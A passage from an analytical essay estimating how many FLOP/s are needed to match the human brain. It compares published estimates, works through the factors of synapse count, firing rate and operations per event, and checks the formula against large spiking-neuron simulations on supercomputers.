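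| Neuron model | c + l | r (Hz) | Whole brain (FLOP/s) | Cortex and thalamus (FLOP/s) | Cortex (FLOP/s) | Whole brain ÷ cortex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Izhikevich | 3 | 0.2 | 1.2 × 10^15 | 3.2 × 10^14 | 3.0 × 10^14 | 4.0 |
| Izhikevich | 13 | 0.2 | 1.6 × 10^15 | 6.6 × 10^14 | 6.2 × 10^14 | 2.5 |
| Izhikevich | 13 | 1 | 3.5 × 10^15 | 2.4 × 10^15 | 2.3 × 10^15 | 1.5 |
| Izhikevich | 200 | 1 | 3.7 × 10^16 | 3.4 × 10^16 | 3.2 × 10^16 | 1.2 |
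| Hodgkin-Huxley | 13 | 1 | 1.1 × 10^17 | 2.3 × 10^16 | 2.1 × 10^16 | 5.0 |

Counting only the cortex divides the neuron term by 5.4 and the synapse term by 1.1, so how much it lowers the estimate depends on which term is larger. The reduction is greatest when synapses receive few spikes and need little computation for each one, or when neurons need a lot of computation. It almost disappears at the top of Carlsmith's ranges for transmission and learning. Including the thalamus hardly changes the estimate in any row.

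Assuming equal firing rates could underestimate the cerebellum's contribution. Its granule cells would have to fire 16 times as often as cortical neurons to cause as many synaptic events. *Mechanisms of human cerebellar dysmetria* describes them as having little spontaneous activity and usually firing only briefly after a sensory stimulus, though a single spike in a mossy fibre tends to set off a burst.

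The table probably overstates the computation that granule cells need. Each has about four inputs, so a model could update it only when a spike arrives, a method that works badly for cells with thousands of inputs. If each input delivered ten spikes a second, a granule cell would receive one every 25 milliseconds on average. A leaky integrate-and-fire model would use perhaps 20 FLOPs per incoming spike. All 69 billion cells would then need about 6 × 10^13 FLOP/s, compared with 9 × 10^14 for Izhikevich's model updated every millisecond. The whole-brain total would be much closer to the cortical one, provided that such a simple model can adequately represent a cell that fires in bursts.

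Purkinje cells could raise the total again. Busch and Hansel counted about 2,750 branch segments per cell. Giving each segment its own non-linear function, at 11 FLOPs every millisecond, would take 8 × 10^14 FLOP/s for 28 million cells. If only the seven or eight main compartments of each cell matter, the total is about 2 × 10^12 FLOP/s.

### People who lack part of the brain

One striking argument for leaving out the cerebellum is that some people are born without one. Michigan Public (2015) describes Jonathan Keleher, who was late to walk and was five when a brain scan showed an empty space where his cerebellum should have been. Jeremy Schmahmann, a neurologist who has spent his career studying the cerebellum, thinks it refines movement, thought and emotion rather than producing them.

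If a person without a cerebellum can do a task, the rest of that person's brain is enough for it. This holds even if the cortex has taken over some of the cerebellum's work. New Statesman reports that researchers suspected this had happened in a Chinese woman with no cerebellum. If it has, such a case is little evidence of what the cerebellum does in other people.

It is harder to determine which tasks people born without a cerebellum can do. According to *Small but Mighty*, a review of common misunderstandings about the cerebellum, the well-studied people born without one all had both motor and cognitive impairments. In an older case, a man known as H. C. became famous because he supposedly moved normally. Richard Boyd, whose father had described H. C.'s brain in 1940, questioned that story after finding his father's papers on the case.

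The evidence is also limited. *Cerebellar Agenesis and Bilateral Polimicrogyria*, a case study that followed one patient over time, notes that many people with the condition die early, so data on living patients are few and inconsistent. The patients researchers can test may be those who coped best, and many have remnants of cerebellar tissue. Because these patients have trouble with coordination, their cases can't show how much computing power is enough for everything a brain can do, including surgery and playing the violin. The cases are more useful for a narrower question, such as how much computation it takes to write code or review a paper, but nobody seems to have shown that people without a cerebellum do such work as well as others.

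Surgeons sometimes remove or disconnect an entire hemisphere of a child's brain to treat severe epilepsy. A researcher interviewed in Pitt Med's *Overheard* says that such patients later recognised both words and faces with about 80% accuracy, whichever hemisphere they had kept. That is impressive for half a cortex, but it may still be below normal. Grens's *Missing Brain Hemisphere Tied to Fortified Neural Networks* describes brain scans of six adults who had the operation as children. They had stronger connections between their brain networks than people with two hemispheres, so the remaining half may not work like half of an ordinary brain. Patients can also still have problems with the senses, movement or language. One of the researchers told CTV News that they hoped to learn how the brain compensates in people with "optimal outcomes", which suggests that these six were not typical patients.

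Even taken at face value, the operation has a limited effect on the estimate. Removing half the cortex in the third row of the table lowers the whole-brain total from 3.5 × 10^15 to 2.3 × 10^15 FLOP/s.

### Regions for running a body

A machine that only reads and writes doesn't need to smell or move limbs. Steven Byrnes, in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, guesses that leaving out such functions would save about a factor of two. Based on regional neuron counts, the saving appears smaller, at least within the cortex. Walløe and colleagues give 1.3 billion neurons for the motor cortex, about 6% of the neocortex, and around 4 billion for the occipital lobe, which mostly handles vision. Leaving out both would remove about a quarter of the neocortex's neurons, but a machine that has to interpret diagrams would still need some replacement for the occipital lobe.

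Byrnes has a different reason for leaving out the cerebellum. He thinks it is a "massive workaround" for the slowness of signals between neurons, a problem that electronic circuits mostly don't have. If so, a machine could do without a cerebellum even if people can't. Byrnes says the cerebellum holds half of the brain's neurons, but Azevedo counted 80%, so leaving it out would exclude more neurons than Byrnes implies. This argument avoids the difficulties with evidence from patients, but it depends on a particular theory of what the cerebellum is for.

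### The case for counting everything

The older view that the cerebellum mainly coordinates movement is now hard to defend. *Small but Mighty* points out that its outer parts expanded in evolution together with the cortex's association regions, which combine information from different senses and support thought. It argues that the same kind of evidence convinced people of the prefrontal cortex's role in human cognition. Colton Casto and Ev Fedorenko identified a region of the cerebellum that closely mirrors the language areas of the neocortex, according to the Kempner Institute's *The Cerebellum Takes the Stage, Playing a New Role*. Busch and Hansel found that Purkinje cells with several main branches are more common towards the back and sides of the cerebellum, and suggest that this shape helps the cells combine many kinds of input.

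A region can be active during language without being necessary for it, so this evidence doesn't prove that a machine needs a cerebellum. But it removes the simplest reason for leaving one out, that the cerebellum only controls muscles.

The case for counting the deep regions is even stronger. The dopamine that some learning rules depend on comes mostly from cells in the midbrain and acts strongly on the striatum. These structures affect what a person wants and which actions they repeat, so a cortex-only model would need some substitute for them. At 1 Hz and 13 FLOPs per event, leaving out all the regions outside the cortex and cerebellum would reduce the total by only about 4%, even with a generous guess of 10,000 synapses per neuron.

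An estimate of how much computing power is *enough* should therefore include the whole brain. Doing so raises the total by a factor of 4 or less in most rows of the table, which is small compared with the uncertainty in c or in the neuron model.

### Knowledge that a language model also has

Byrnes also argues that the cortex stores far less information than its number of synapses suggests. He estimates that at least 10% of the cortex mainly stores information that a large language model from 2022 also stores, such as grammar, vocabulary and celebrity gossip. He means parts of the temporal lobe, the angular gyrus, the hippocampus and the prefrontal cortex, which brain scans and injuries link to language and general knowledge.

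He then estimates how much information the cortex holds, starting from GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which has 175 billion parameters. He guesses that GPT-3 could be compressed to 100 gigabytes and that it contains 100 times as much of this kind of material as any person knows, which gives about 1 gigabyte for a tenth of the cortex. The whole cortex would then hold 10 gigabytes, or about 10^11 bits. Spread over 10^14 synapses, that is a thousandth of a bit per synapse.

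A commenter under the post objected that this was "essentially assuming the conclusion". The argument works only if a 2022 language model already stores everything that human-level language ability requires, but how much capacity that ability needs is the question at issue. The commenter added that spare capacity may help with learning even if the final knowledge would fit in less space. Byrnes asked in reply what all the extra information could be, since small models already recognise speech, label images and control robots at least fairly well.

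In 2024, Byrnes raised his limit to 100 gigabytes, partly because of Kim Peek, a man who reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word. He also admitted that he had been careless about the difference between useful information and the capacity to store it. A brain that is still learning may need to keep track of a huge number of possible explanations, nearly all of them wrong, in case evidence for one builds up. This is close to the commenter's point about spare capacity, but Byrnes did not change his overall conclusions.

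Even the original figure would lower an estimate in FLOP/s only slightly. Leaving out a tenth of the cortex removes less than a tenth of the whole-brain total, and the language model that replaces it also requires computation. A small store of information also doesn't imply few operations. In Byrnes's example, hundreds of thousands of small patches of the visual cortex each have to learn separately how to detect edges. A program could save a lot of memory by storing one edge detector and using it everywhere, but it would still have to do the arithmetic for every patch.

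## Which assumptions produce the spread from 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s?

Older estimates of the brain's computing power differ mostly because they assume different values for r, the rate at which spikes reach a synapse. Better evidence has since narrowed the plausible range of r, and most of the remaining spread comes from c, the number of operations per synaptic event. Estimates far above 10^17 usually use a different counting method.

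### Eleven estimates compared

Carlsmith's literature review gives the factors behind most of the older estimates. In *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain*, Ma and Guo (2025) multiplied 86 billion neurons by 1,000 to 10,000 FLOPs per spike and by 1,000 to 2,000 spikes per second. Adding n inputs takes n − 1 additions, so their FLOPs per spike are effectively a synapse count, with one operation per synapse.

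In a 2015 blog post, the machine-learning researcher Tim Dettmers treated each neuron as a small convolutional network, rather than simply multiplying synapses by spikes. A convolutional network is an artificial network that applies the same grid of weights at every position of its input. In *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, Sachin Sharma took 10^16 FLOP/s as a central value from published estimates between 10^15 and 10^17, without making a new count.

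The last column of the table replaces each author's firing rate with 1 Hz.

| Estimate | S | r (Hz) | Operations per event | Unit | Published result (per second) | Result at 1 Hz |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merkle, 1989 | 10^15 | 10 | 1 | synaptic operations | 10^16 | 10^15 |
| Mead, 1990 | 10^16 | 10 | 1 | "complex operations" | 10^16 | 10^16 |
| Freitas, 1996 | 10^13 | 10 | 1/64 | FLOPs, from bits | 10^12 | 1.6 × 10^11 |
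| Bostrom, 1998 | 5 × 10^14 | 100 | 5 | operations, from bits | 10^17 | 2.5 × 10^15 |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | 10^14 | 200 | 1 | calculations | 2 × 10^16 | 10^14 |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | 10^14 | 200 | 1,000 | calculations | 10^19 | 10^17 |
| Dettmers, 2015 | – | – | – | FLOPs | 10^21 | – |
| Tegmark, 2017 | 10^15 | 1 | 1 | FLOPs | 10^15 | 10^15 |
| Carlsmith, 2020 | 10^14–10^15 | 0.1–1 | 1–100 | FLOPs | 10^13–10^17 | 10^14–10^17 |
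| Ma and Guo, 2025 | 8.6 × 10^13 to 8.6 × 10^14 | 1,000–2,000 | 1 | FLOPs | 8.6 × 10^16 to 1.7 × 10^18 | 8.6 × 10^13 to 8.6 × 10^14 |
| *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, 2026 | – | – | – | FLOPs | 10^16 | – |

The chip designer Carver Mead multiplied 10^16 synapses by ten spikes per second and got 10^16 operations per second. Carlsmith points out that the product is actually 10^17. The mistake is probably in the synapse count, since 10^16 is ten times the top of the usual range. With 10^15 synapses, Mead's estimate would match Merkle's.

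The estimates also differ in how they convert synaptic events into operations. Robert Freitas counted each event as one bit and then divided by 64, because the largest supercomputers of the time worked with 64-bit numbers. Bostrom assumed five bits per event and counted each bit as an operation. For the same number of synaptic events, Bostrom's method gives 320 times as much computation as Freitas's. Neither conversion matches what a program would do, since adding a weight to a total takes one FLOP however many bits the weight has.

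### What a common firing rate does

The estimates by Merkle, Bostrom, Kurzweil (1999), Tegmark, and Ma and Guo are easy to compare because they all multiply synapses by spikes, allow one to five operations per event and contain no obvious errors. As published, they run from 10^15 to 1.7 × 10^18, a factor of 1,700. Recalculated with a firing rate of 1 Hz, they run from 8.6 × 10^13 to 2.5 × 10^15, a factor of about 30. If all five also used 2 × 10^14 synapses, four would give 2 × 10^14 operations per second, and Bostrom's would give 10^15 because he counts five bits per event.

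Ma and Guo's estimate changes most, from the highest of the five to the lowest. They used the maximum firing rate that the pause after each spike allows, rather than an average. The brain's energy supply could not sustain an average a hundredth as high. Even in their own simulations of ten-neuron networks, the busiest network fired at only about 340 Hz.

Ma and Guo's second method starts from how much information the brain might store. They put this at 7.5 × 10^18 bytes and assumed that the brain processes all of it every 50 milliseconds. Each FLOP handles three 64-bit numbers, two inputs and one output, which gives 6.24 × 10^18 FLOP/s. But the storage figure assumes that neurons can distinguish moments 5.4 × 10^-44 seconds apart. This is the Planck time, which they describe as the physical limit of time, whereas a spike lasts about a thousandth of a second.

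A more detailed estimate can still imply a firing rate that is too high. Carlsmith cites a 2012 study in which Martins and colleagues treated different regions and types of neuron separately. They estimated 4.3 × 10^15 synaptic events per second, which would use more than twice the brain's entire energy supply, according to the figures derived from Lennie's budget.

In *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, Sharma instead attributes the spread to which processes are counted, with spikes at synapses alone giving the low end of the published range and dendrites, neuromodulators and glia raising the total by orders of magnitude. This fits some of the highest estimates well, but not most of the table. Merkle, Bostrom and Tegmark all counted spikes at synapses, yet their estimates span a hundredfold range. Carlsmith attributes the variation among such estimates mainly to synapse counts and firing rates.

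### Which factor matters most

Carlsmith estimates 10^13 to 10^15 synaptic events per second and 1 to 100 FLOPs per event, which gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s for synaptic transmission. The total reaches 10^13 only if the synapse count, firing rate and FLOPs per event are all at the low end of their ranges, and 10^17 only if all three are at the high end, so most combinations fall well between these totals.

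To see how the combinations are distributed, suppose the three factors are independent and each is equally likely to fall anywhere in its range on a logarithmic scale. S is then as likely to lie between 1 and 2 × 10^14 as between 5 × 10^14 and 10^15. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log C = log S + log r + log c.

The number of FLOP per event, c, accounts for two thirds of the variance in the logarithm of the estimate. If a quantity is spread evenly over w orders of magnitude, its base-10 logarithm has a variance of w²/12. The synapse count S and the firing rate r each cover one order of magnitude, so each contributes 1/12, while c covers two and contributes 4/12. If the three vary independently, the total variance is 6/12.

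The distribution is symmetric about the middle of the range, so the median is 10^15 FLOP/s. The chance that the total lies within x orders of magnitude of 10^13 is x³/12, for x up to 1. This chance reaches 5% at x = 0.84, and by symmetry the same distance applies at the top of the range. The central 90% of estimates therefore runs from 10^13.8 to 10^16.2, or from 7 × 10^13 to 1.4 × 10^16 FLOP/s. Only one combination in twelve gives less than 10^14, and the same share gives more than 10^16.

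The next table shows how much the range would narrow if researchers knew one factor exactly and its value were in the middle of its own range.

| Factor known | Central 90% (FLOP/s) | Top divided by bottom |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7 × 10^13 to 1.4 × 10^16 | 200 |
| S or r | 9 × 10^13 to 1.1 × 10^16 | 130 |
| c | 2 × 10^14 to 5 × 10^15 | 23 |

Counting every synapse in the brain would therefore barely improve the estimate. The table understates the importance of c, because the brain's energy supply makes it unlikely that S and r are both high. The synapse counts and energy budgets best fit a narrower range of 4 × 10^13 to 2 × 10^14 events per second, and within that range c accounts for about 90% of the variance.

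These percentages follow from the ranges, and the range for c is largely a judgement. If only the known complications of synaptic transmission matter, c is about 3 and the top of the range is far too high.

### Adding neurons and learning

The calculation so far covers only transmission. The next table adds the rest of the formula. It assumes that learning takes 1 to 100 FLOPs per event, varying independently of c. For the neurons, it uses either Izhikevich's model, at 1.3 × 10^15 FLOP/s for the whole brain, or Carlsmith's full range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. The last row again treats every value on the logarithmic scale as equally likely.

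| Included in the total | 5% of estimates are below | Median | 5% of estimates are above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transmission | 7 × 10^13 | 10^15 | 1.4 × 10^16 |
| Transmission and learning | 3 × 10^14 | 3 × 10^15 | 2.5 × 10^16 |
| Both, with Izhikevich neurons | 1.6 × 10^15 | 4 × 10^15 | 3 × 10^16 |
| Both, with neuron costs of 10^13–10^17 | 6 × 10^14 | 8 × 10^15 | 7 × 10^16 |

Learning triples the median, and the full range of neuron costs raises it to eight times its original value. The low end moves most, because the total can be small only if every term is small. If each neuron is simulated with an Izhikevich model updated every millisecond, the total is at least 1.3 × 10^15 FLOP/s, even if synapses need no computation. Totals near 10^13 therefore require very simple neurons, such as rectifiers, as well as few spikes and simple synapses.

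The last row probably gives too much weight to neuron models that need a lot of compute. It makes 10^16 to 10^17 FLOP/s as likely as 10^14 to 10^15, although Carlsmith thinks the 10^17 FLOP/s needed for Hodgkin-Huxley neurons is more than the brain's tasks require.

### Ways out of the range

AI Impacts found published estimates from 10^12 to 10^28 FLOPS. The highest come from changing what the estimate counts, since no plausible values of S, r and c would produce them.

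Updating every synapse at every time step raises the estimate by multiplying its synaptic part by 1/(r·Δt), where r is the firing rate and Δt is the length of the time step. Allowing many calculations for each neuron's dendrites also raises it. In 2005, Kurzweil allowed 1,000 calculations per synaptic event for this purpose and got 10^19 per second. His total was that high mainly because of the firing rate he assumed. With 2 × 10^14 synapses at 1 Hz, the same allowance gives 2 × 10^17, just above the usual range.

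Dettmers's total depends much more on his choice of model. He assumed 100 million Purkinje cells, each with 100,000 inputs over five time steps and a filter of 10 × 1,000 × 5 weights. Applying 50,000 weights at each of 500,000 input positions takes 2.5 × 10^10 multiplications per cell, or 2.5 × 10^18 for all of them. With one addition per multiplication and 200 repetitions a second, that comes to 10^21 FLOP/s, close to his published 1.075 × 10^21. If this reconstruction is right, nearly all of the total comes from multiplying each input by 50,000 weights. A Purkinje cell that only added its inputs would need one operation per input. His cell count is also about four to seven times higher than the estimates of 15 to 28 million.

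The highest estimates come from counting or simulating molecules. In 2002, the philosopher Paul Thagard counted proteins as processors and estimated 10^21 calculations per second. He wrote that a billion proteins in each of 100 billion neurons make 10^17 in all, but the product is 10^20. Jack Tuszynski reached 10^21 FLOP/s in 2006 by counting possible states of microtubules, the protein tubes that help cells keep their shape. In a 2018 talk, the neuroscientist Henry Markram estimated that simulating the brain's molecules in real time would take about 4 × 10^29 FLOP/s.

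| What the model includes | Source of the figure | FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| Every synapse, updated each millisecond | 10^14–10^15 synapses, 1–100 FLOPs per update | 10^17–10^20 |
| A seven-layer network for each neuron | Based on Beniaguev and colleagues | 2 × 10^21 |
| Detailed electrical simulation of each neuron | Carlsmith, very roughly | 10^24 |
| The cell's chemistry | Sandberg and Bostrom | 10^25 |
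| States of protein complexes | Sandberg and Bostrom | 10^27 |
| Molecules, in real time | Markram | 4 × 10^29 |

These figures are estimates of the computing power needed to run a particular kind of simulation. They are also estimates of what the brain's tasks require only if no simpler computation could perform those tasks, and in most cases nobody has shown that.

### Signals the formula leaves out

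Carlsmith guessed that the signals missing from the formula would add little, based on separate arguments about glia, electrical synapses and neuromodulators, the chemicals neurons release to influence whole groups of cells. Neuropeptides, which are neuromodulators, can drift hundreds of micrometres and last for minutes, and a nerve ending may fire about 400 times before it releases one packet of them. Glia are about as numerous as neurons, so if they needed as much computation per cell, the total would at most double. They probably need less, since a non-neuronal cell uses only about 3% as much energy as a neuron. Electrical synapses are thought to be much rarer than chemical ones, and Pearlmutter expected them to be easy to model because they respond roughly linearly and without delay.

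Each argument has a weak point. Slow chemical signals could still require a lot of computation if there are many kinds and they interact in complicated ways, which Marblestone found hard to rule out. Eve Marder, who studies small circuits in crustaceans, added that slow and fast processes affect each other, so a model may not be able to treat them separately. Astrocytes, a type of glial cell, can detect activity at a single synapse and respond within about 120 milliseconds, and in zebrafish they seem to keep track of failed actions and trigger a change of behaviour. The human brain has at least 17 billion astrocytes, so one study's estimate of two million synapses per astrocyte can't be typical, because 100 million such cells would cover the whole brain. If each synapse had one astrocyte that registered every spike, c would rise by only about one addition, though processing the signal afterwards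 could take more. Electrical synapses may need updating at every time step, so even a small number could add a lot of computation.

### Whether agreement is evidence

Merkle used ten times as many synapses as Kurzweil and a twentieth of the firing rate. These differences largely cancel, so the similarity of their estimates, 10^16 and 2 × 10^16, doesn't confirm either one. Even estimates with the same inputs would not be independent evidence, because they share a method. Carlsmith warns that if the basic approach is wrong, none of them is a good guide. Sharma's 10^16 adds no further evidence, since it came from earlier estimates.

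Some methods that look different are closely related. AI Impacts first estimated the brain's traversed edges per second, a measure of how fast a computer can follow links through a network. Its range, 1.8 × 10^13 to 6.4 × 10^14, is the number of synapses times the firing rate. Eight supercomputers had about 500 FLOP/s of capacity for each edge they could follow per second, so AI Impacts put the brain at 9 × 10^15 to 3.4 × 10^17 FLOP/s. This is the usual multiplication with c set to about 500, a ratio that comes from how engineers balance supercomputers and has no evident connection to synapses.

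Merkle made a more useful check by estimating how much energy a spike uses to travel a given distance and how many synapses it passes on the way. This gave about 2 × 10^15 synaptic operations per second, a fifth of his other result. It is evidence about S·r but not about c, the factor that matters most.

Mistakes about synapse counts or firing rates have little effect on estimates that start from what a brain region does. In 1988, the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that a computer could do the retina's work with 10^9 calculations per second, and scaled this up to 10^14 for the brain. Eric Drexler compared AI systems with the brain regions that do similar work and concluded that less than 10^15 FLOP/s would be enough. It is encouraging that these results fall within the same range, but Moravec's assumes that the retina is typical of the brain, and Drexler's assumes that the AI systems do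 the same work as the brain regions. Carlsmith treats estimates based on the visual cortex as weak evidence that 10^13 to 10^17 is not much too low. Estimates based on some recent network models of retinal neurons are higher, but he considers them even weaker evidence.

### Simple or complex until shown otherwise

The experts Carlsmith consulted disagree about the burden of proof. Markus Meister of Caltech is among those who start with simple models. Stephen Larson, who works on OpenWorm, a project to simulate the worm *C. elegans*, thinks that with this much uncertainty, one should plan for the worst case. Dettmers took a similar position. He listed a dozen mechanisms that his estimate of 10^21 FLOP/s left out, including glia, electrical synapses and gene regulation, and called the estimate a lower bound.

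Those who favour simple models can point to a circuit of about 30 neurons in the stomachs of crabs and lobsters. The circuit produces rhythms that control muscles, and single-compartment neuron models reproduce these rhythms well. In 2004, researchers simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-cell model and found that very different synapses and cell properties could produce nearly the same rhythm. Carlsmith suspects that a program could generate such a rhythm without modelling neurons at all. Marder, an expert on this circuit, cautioned that its biology also ensures that it changes smoothly between modes of operation, which most models fail to capture.

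Several experts took the small amount of information a neuron sends out as another sign that its calculation is simple. With 1,000 to 10,000 synapses at 1 Hz, and spikes timed to the millisecond, a neuron receives about 10,000 to 100,000 bits per second and sends out perhaps 10. These numbers alone don't show that the calculation is simple, because a problem with a short input and output can still take a lot of computation. Carlsmith gives the example of a number about 800 bits long that took roughly 900 years of processor time to factor. But neurons don't seem to be factoring numbers, and he thinks someone may yet develop a good argument from their low output.

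Two experts argued that evolution may have rearranged simple neurons rather than put complicated computation inside them, since the earliest neurons probably did something very simple and neurons in the human brain don't look very different from those of simple animals. De Schutter argued instead that evolution works by adding complexity. Dettmers argued that an organ that uses so much energy must have evolved to be close to optimal. But natural selection would have favoured brains that save energy, and a design that saves energy in living cells doesn't necessarily take many FLOP/s to imitate.

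The successes of simple models may also be a biased sample, because neuroscientists report the circuits they can explain. If the other circuits remain unexplained because they are more complex, the successes are weak evidence about them. Carlsmith thinks the reason may instead be that inputs and outputs are harder to measure deep in the cortex than near the senses and muscles. The failure to simulate *C. elegans* is also weak evidence for high estimates, since a lack of computing power doesn't seem to be the main obstacle.

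More data might not settle the dispute quickly. In 2017, Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulated 6502 microprocessor, in which they could record and manipulate every transistor. The methods revealed interesting patterns but did not show how the chip processes information. Several experts admitted that views on the brain's complexity, sometimes including their own, can come from gut feeling, training, or wanting their research to matter.

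Neuroscientists can reasonably keep studying every detail while expecting most of them to prove unnecessary. Carlsmith is interested in that expectation, and his point about learning, that ignorance is no reason to expect a high FLOP/s estimate, seems right here too. But it doesn't justify a low estimate either, and nobody has shown that simple models are adequate for a whole brain.

### Carlsmith's probabilities

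Carlsmith thinks 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough, and he puts the chance of needing more than 10^21 FLOP/s under 10%. Both are degrees of personal confidence. He sees reasons to think the requirement lies above his range and reasons to think it lies below, and finds the reasons for a lower figure stronger.

His median for the kind of brain model he takes most seriously is also around 10^15 FLOP/s. That is lower than the totals in the table that includes neurons and learning, where Izhikevich neurons alone need slightly more than 10^15. Part of the difference comes from rounding, mostly to the nearest order of magnitude. Also, 10^15 could be enough to do the brain's tasks even if a neuron-by-neuron model needs more, because another program could do them more efficiently. Someone who doubts that such a program exists has reason to use a figure several times higher.

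The 10^21 figure relies heavily on a separate argument from physics. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit takes at least about 3 × 10^-21 joules at body temperature, so a 20-watt brain can erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits per second. If each operation erases at least eight bits, the limit is just below 10^21 operations per second. Sandberg's published limit of 1.6 × 10^22 bits per second is higher because he used 1.3 × 10^-21 joules per bit, apparently by taking a base-10 logarithm instead of the natural logarithm in the formula.

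Ma and Guo tried to support their estimate of 6.24 × 10^18 FLOP/s with the same principle. They calculated that this rate, at 128 bits per operation, would need at least 2.37 watts, which is less than the 3 watts or so that the brain spends on computing and communication. But any lower estimate would need even less power, so this test can rule out estimates that are too high but can't show that theirs is right.

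Carlsmith doesn't consider the argument from physics conclusive. It limits how many bits the brain can erase, but he is estimating how many FLOPs a different machine would need. Some physical processes are far harder to calculate than to carry out, and if the brain makes good use of them, imitating it could take more FLOPs than the limit suggests. Several of the experts he consulted were nonetheless quite confident in arguments of this kind, and he gives weight to the lower estimates from his other methods.

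## What do large brain simulations on supercomputers actually cost?

Several teams have simulated networks with a billion neurons or more, and two have reached the human total of 86 billion. We can check the formula against their running times. For a rough comparison, we multiply each machine's peak speed by how many times slower than real time the simulation ran. A machine would reach its peak speed only if its arithmetic units never waited. If a machine with a peak of 10^15 FLOP/s takes 100 seconds to simulate one second of activity, a real-time run would need a peak of about 10^17 FLOP/s. By this measure, simple neuron models at human scale need between 7 × 10^18 and 5 × 10^20 FLOP/s, thousands of times more than the formula gives.

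### IBM's exaflop projection

In 2009, Rajagopal Ananthanarayanan and colleagues at IBM simulated about a billion spiking neurons and 10 trillion synapses that could learn. They used a Blue Gene/P supercomputer with 147,456 processors and 144 terabytes of memory. The Register's *IBM lab builds computerized cat brain* (2009) put the machine's speed at 5 × 10^14 FLOP/s, the model at 4.5% of the human cortex and the simulation at 1/83 of real time. It also reported IBM's projection that a real-time simulation of the whole human cortex would take 4 petabytes of memory and more than 10^18 FLOP/s. Berkeley Lab, which took part in the project, gave the same figure for speed. The reported numbers nearly reproduce it:

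5 × 10^14 × 83 / 0.045 = 9.2 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

Modha, who led the project, described the simulation as 100 to 1,000 times slower than real time. The figure of 83 is probably the slowdown per hertz of average firing rate. If so, the projection assumes that neurons fire once a second. A survey in *Digital Twin Brain* (Lu, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) lists another IBM model from 2009, with 1.6 billion neurons and connections based on the cat's brain, as 643 times slower per hertz. Scaled to 2 × 10^14 synapses at 1 Hz, that model would need 7 × 10^18 FLOP/s.

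### Larger networks, faster machines

The same survey describes several runs on Japan's K computer. In one, Susanne Kunkel and colleagues used 82,944 of its processors to simulate 1.86 billion neurons and 11.1 trillion synapses. Simulating one second of activity took 2,482 seconds, or about 41 minutes. The processors had a combined peak of about 1.06 × 10^16 FLOP/s.

The last column of the table is peak speed multiplied by slowdown, scaled up to 2 × 10^14 synapses. All the models use point neurons.

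| Run | Neurons | Synapses | Time step (ms) | Peak (FLOP/s) | Slowdown | Needed for a real-time human brain (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, 2009 | 1.6 × 10^9 | 8.9 × 10^12 | 0.1 | 5 × 10^14 | 643 at 1 Hz | 7 × 10^18 |
| K computer, Kunkel | 1.9 × 10^9 | 1.1 × 10^13 | 0.1 | 1.1 × 10^16 | 2,482 | 5 × 10^20 |
| K computer, Igarashi | 6.0 × 10^9 | 2.5 × 10^13 | 0.1 | 8 × 10^15 | 322 | 2 × 10^19 |
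| Fudan University, 2023 | 8.6 × 10^10 | 4.8 × 10^13 | 1 | 1.3 × 10^17 | 65 | 3 × 10^19 |

The two K computer runs differ by a factor of more than 20 although they used the same hardware. Igarashi's model connected neurons according to the distance between them, which lets a program keep many of the spikes on the same processor or a nearby one. Software also affects the running time. JARA's *Ready for Exascale* describes a network of half a billion neurons that took 28.5 minutes per simulated second on a German supercomputer until researchers sped it up by reorganising the data.

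Neuron counts alone are a poor guide to running time. A third run on the K computer simulated 68 billion neurons of a human-scale cerebellum at a slowdown of 416. The network had 37 times as many neurons as Kunkel's but took a sixth of the time. Lu and colleagues give cerebellar neurons only 85 synapses each, so the network had about half as many synapses as Kunkel's, and its regular layers are easy to divide among processors.

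The table leaves out a widely reported project on JUPITER, a supercomputer in Germany. Futurism wrote that researchers had demonstrated a network matching the human cortex's 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections. But *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* (Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues, 2025) presents a network of that size as an extrapolation. The team's largest simulation had 230 million neurons and 2.6 trillion synapses, and ran on 1,024 graphics processors (GPUs) of a different supercomputer. For larger networks, they had four GPUs build their share of the connections without simulating any activity, to estimate the memory and preparation time the full network would need. The results show that a cortex-sized network should fit on JUPITER, but not how long it would take to run.

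### The Fudan simulation, operation by operation

The Fudan simulation allows the best comparison of the formula with a real machine, because Lu and colleagues published their equations and the speeds they measured. They simulated 86 billion leaky integrate-and-fire neurons on 14,012 GPUs with a combined peak of 1.26 × 10^17 FLOP/s. At an average firing rate of 7 Hz, simulating one second of activity took 65 seconds.

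Each neuron has four kinds of receptor, and the program updates it once a millisecond. For each kind, it lets the conductance decay, multiplies it by a constant and by a voltage difference, and adds the resulting current to a total. That takes 5 FLOPs per kind, or 20 in all. The leak, the background noise and the new voltage bring the count to roughly 30. Adding a weight for each synaptic event takes one more. For one simulated second, the formula gives

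neurons: 8.6 × 10^10 × 30 / 0.001 = 2.6 × 10^15 FLOPs

synapses: 4.8 × 10^13 × 7 × 1 = 3.3 × 10^14 FLOPs

or 2.9 × 10^15 in total. Spread over 65 seconds, this is 4.5 × 10^13 FLOP/s, about 0.04% of the machine's peak. A machine that did this arithmetic without ever waiting could run the model in real time with 2.9 × 10^15 FLOP/s. At the efficiency the Fudan team achieved, it would need a peak of 8 × 10^18, which is 2,800 times more.

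Lu and colleagues also measured low efficiency. Each GPU has a peak of about 9 × 10^12 FLOP/s, but it reached 1.5 × 10^11 (1.7% of peak) while calculating synaptic currents and 5.4 × 10^10 while updating voltages. It reached only 2 to 3 × 10^9, about 0.03% of peak, while adding up incoming spikes, the step that corresponds to S·r·c.

The average firing rate of 7 Hz is well above the plausible range for a human brain, but a lower rate would not have made the simulation much faster. Raising the rate to 15 Hz increased the time per simulated second from 65 to 78.8 seconds, and raising it to 30 Hz increased the time to 118.8 seconds. Extrapolating linearly from the 7 Hz and 15 Hz results gives about 55 seconds at 1 Hz. Most of the running time at low rates therefore goes to work the program does at every step, regardless of the number of spikes.

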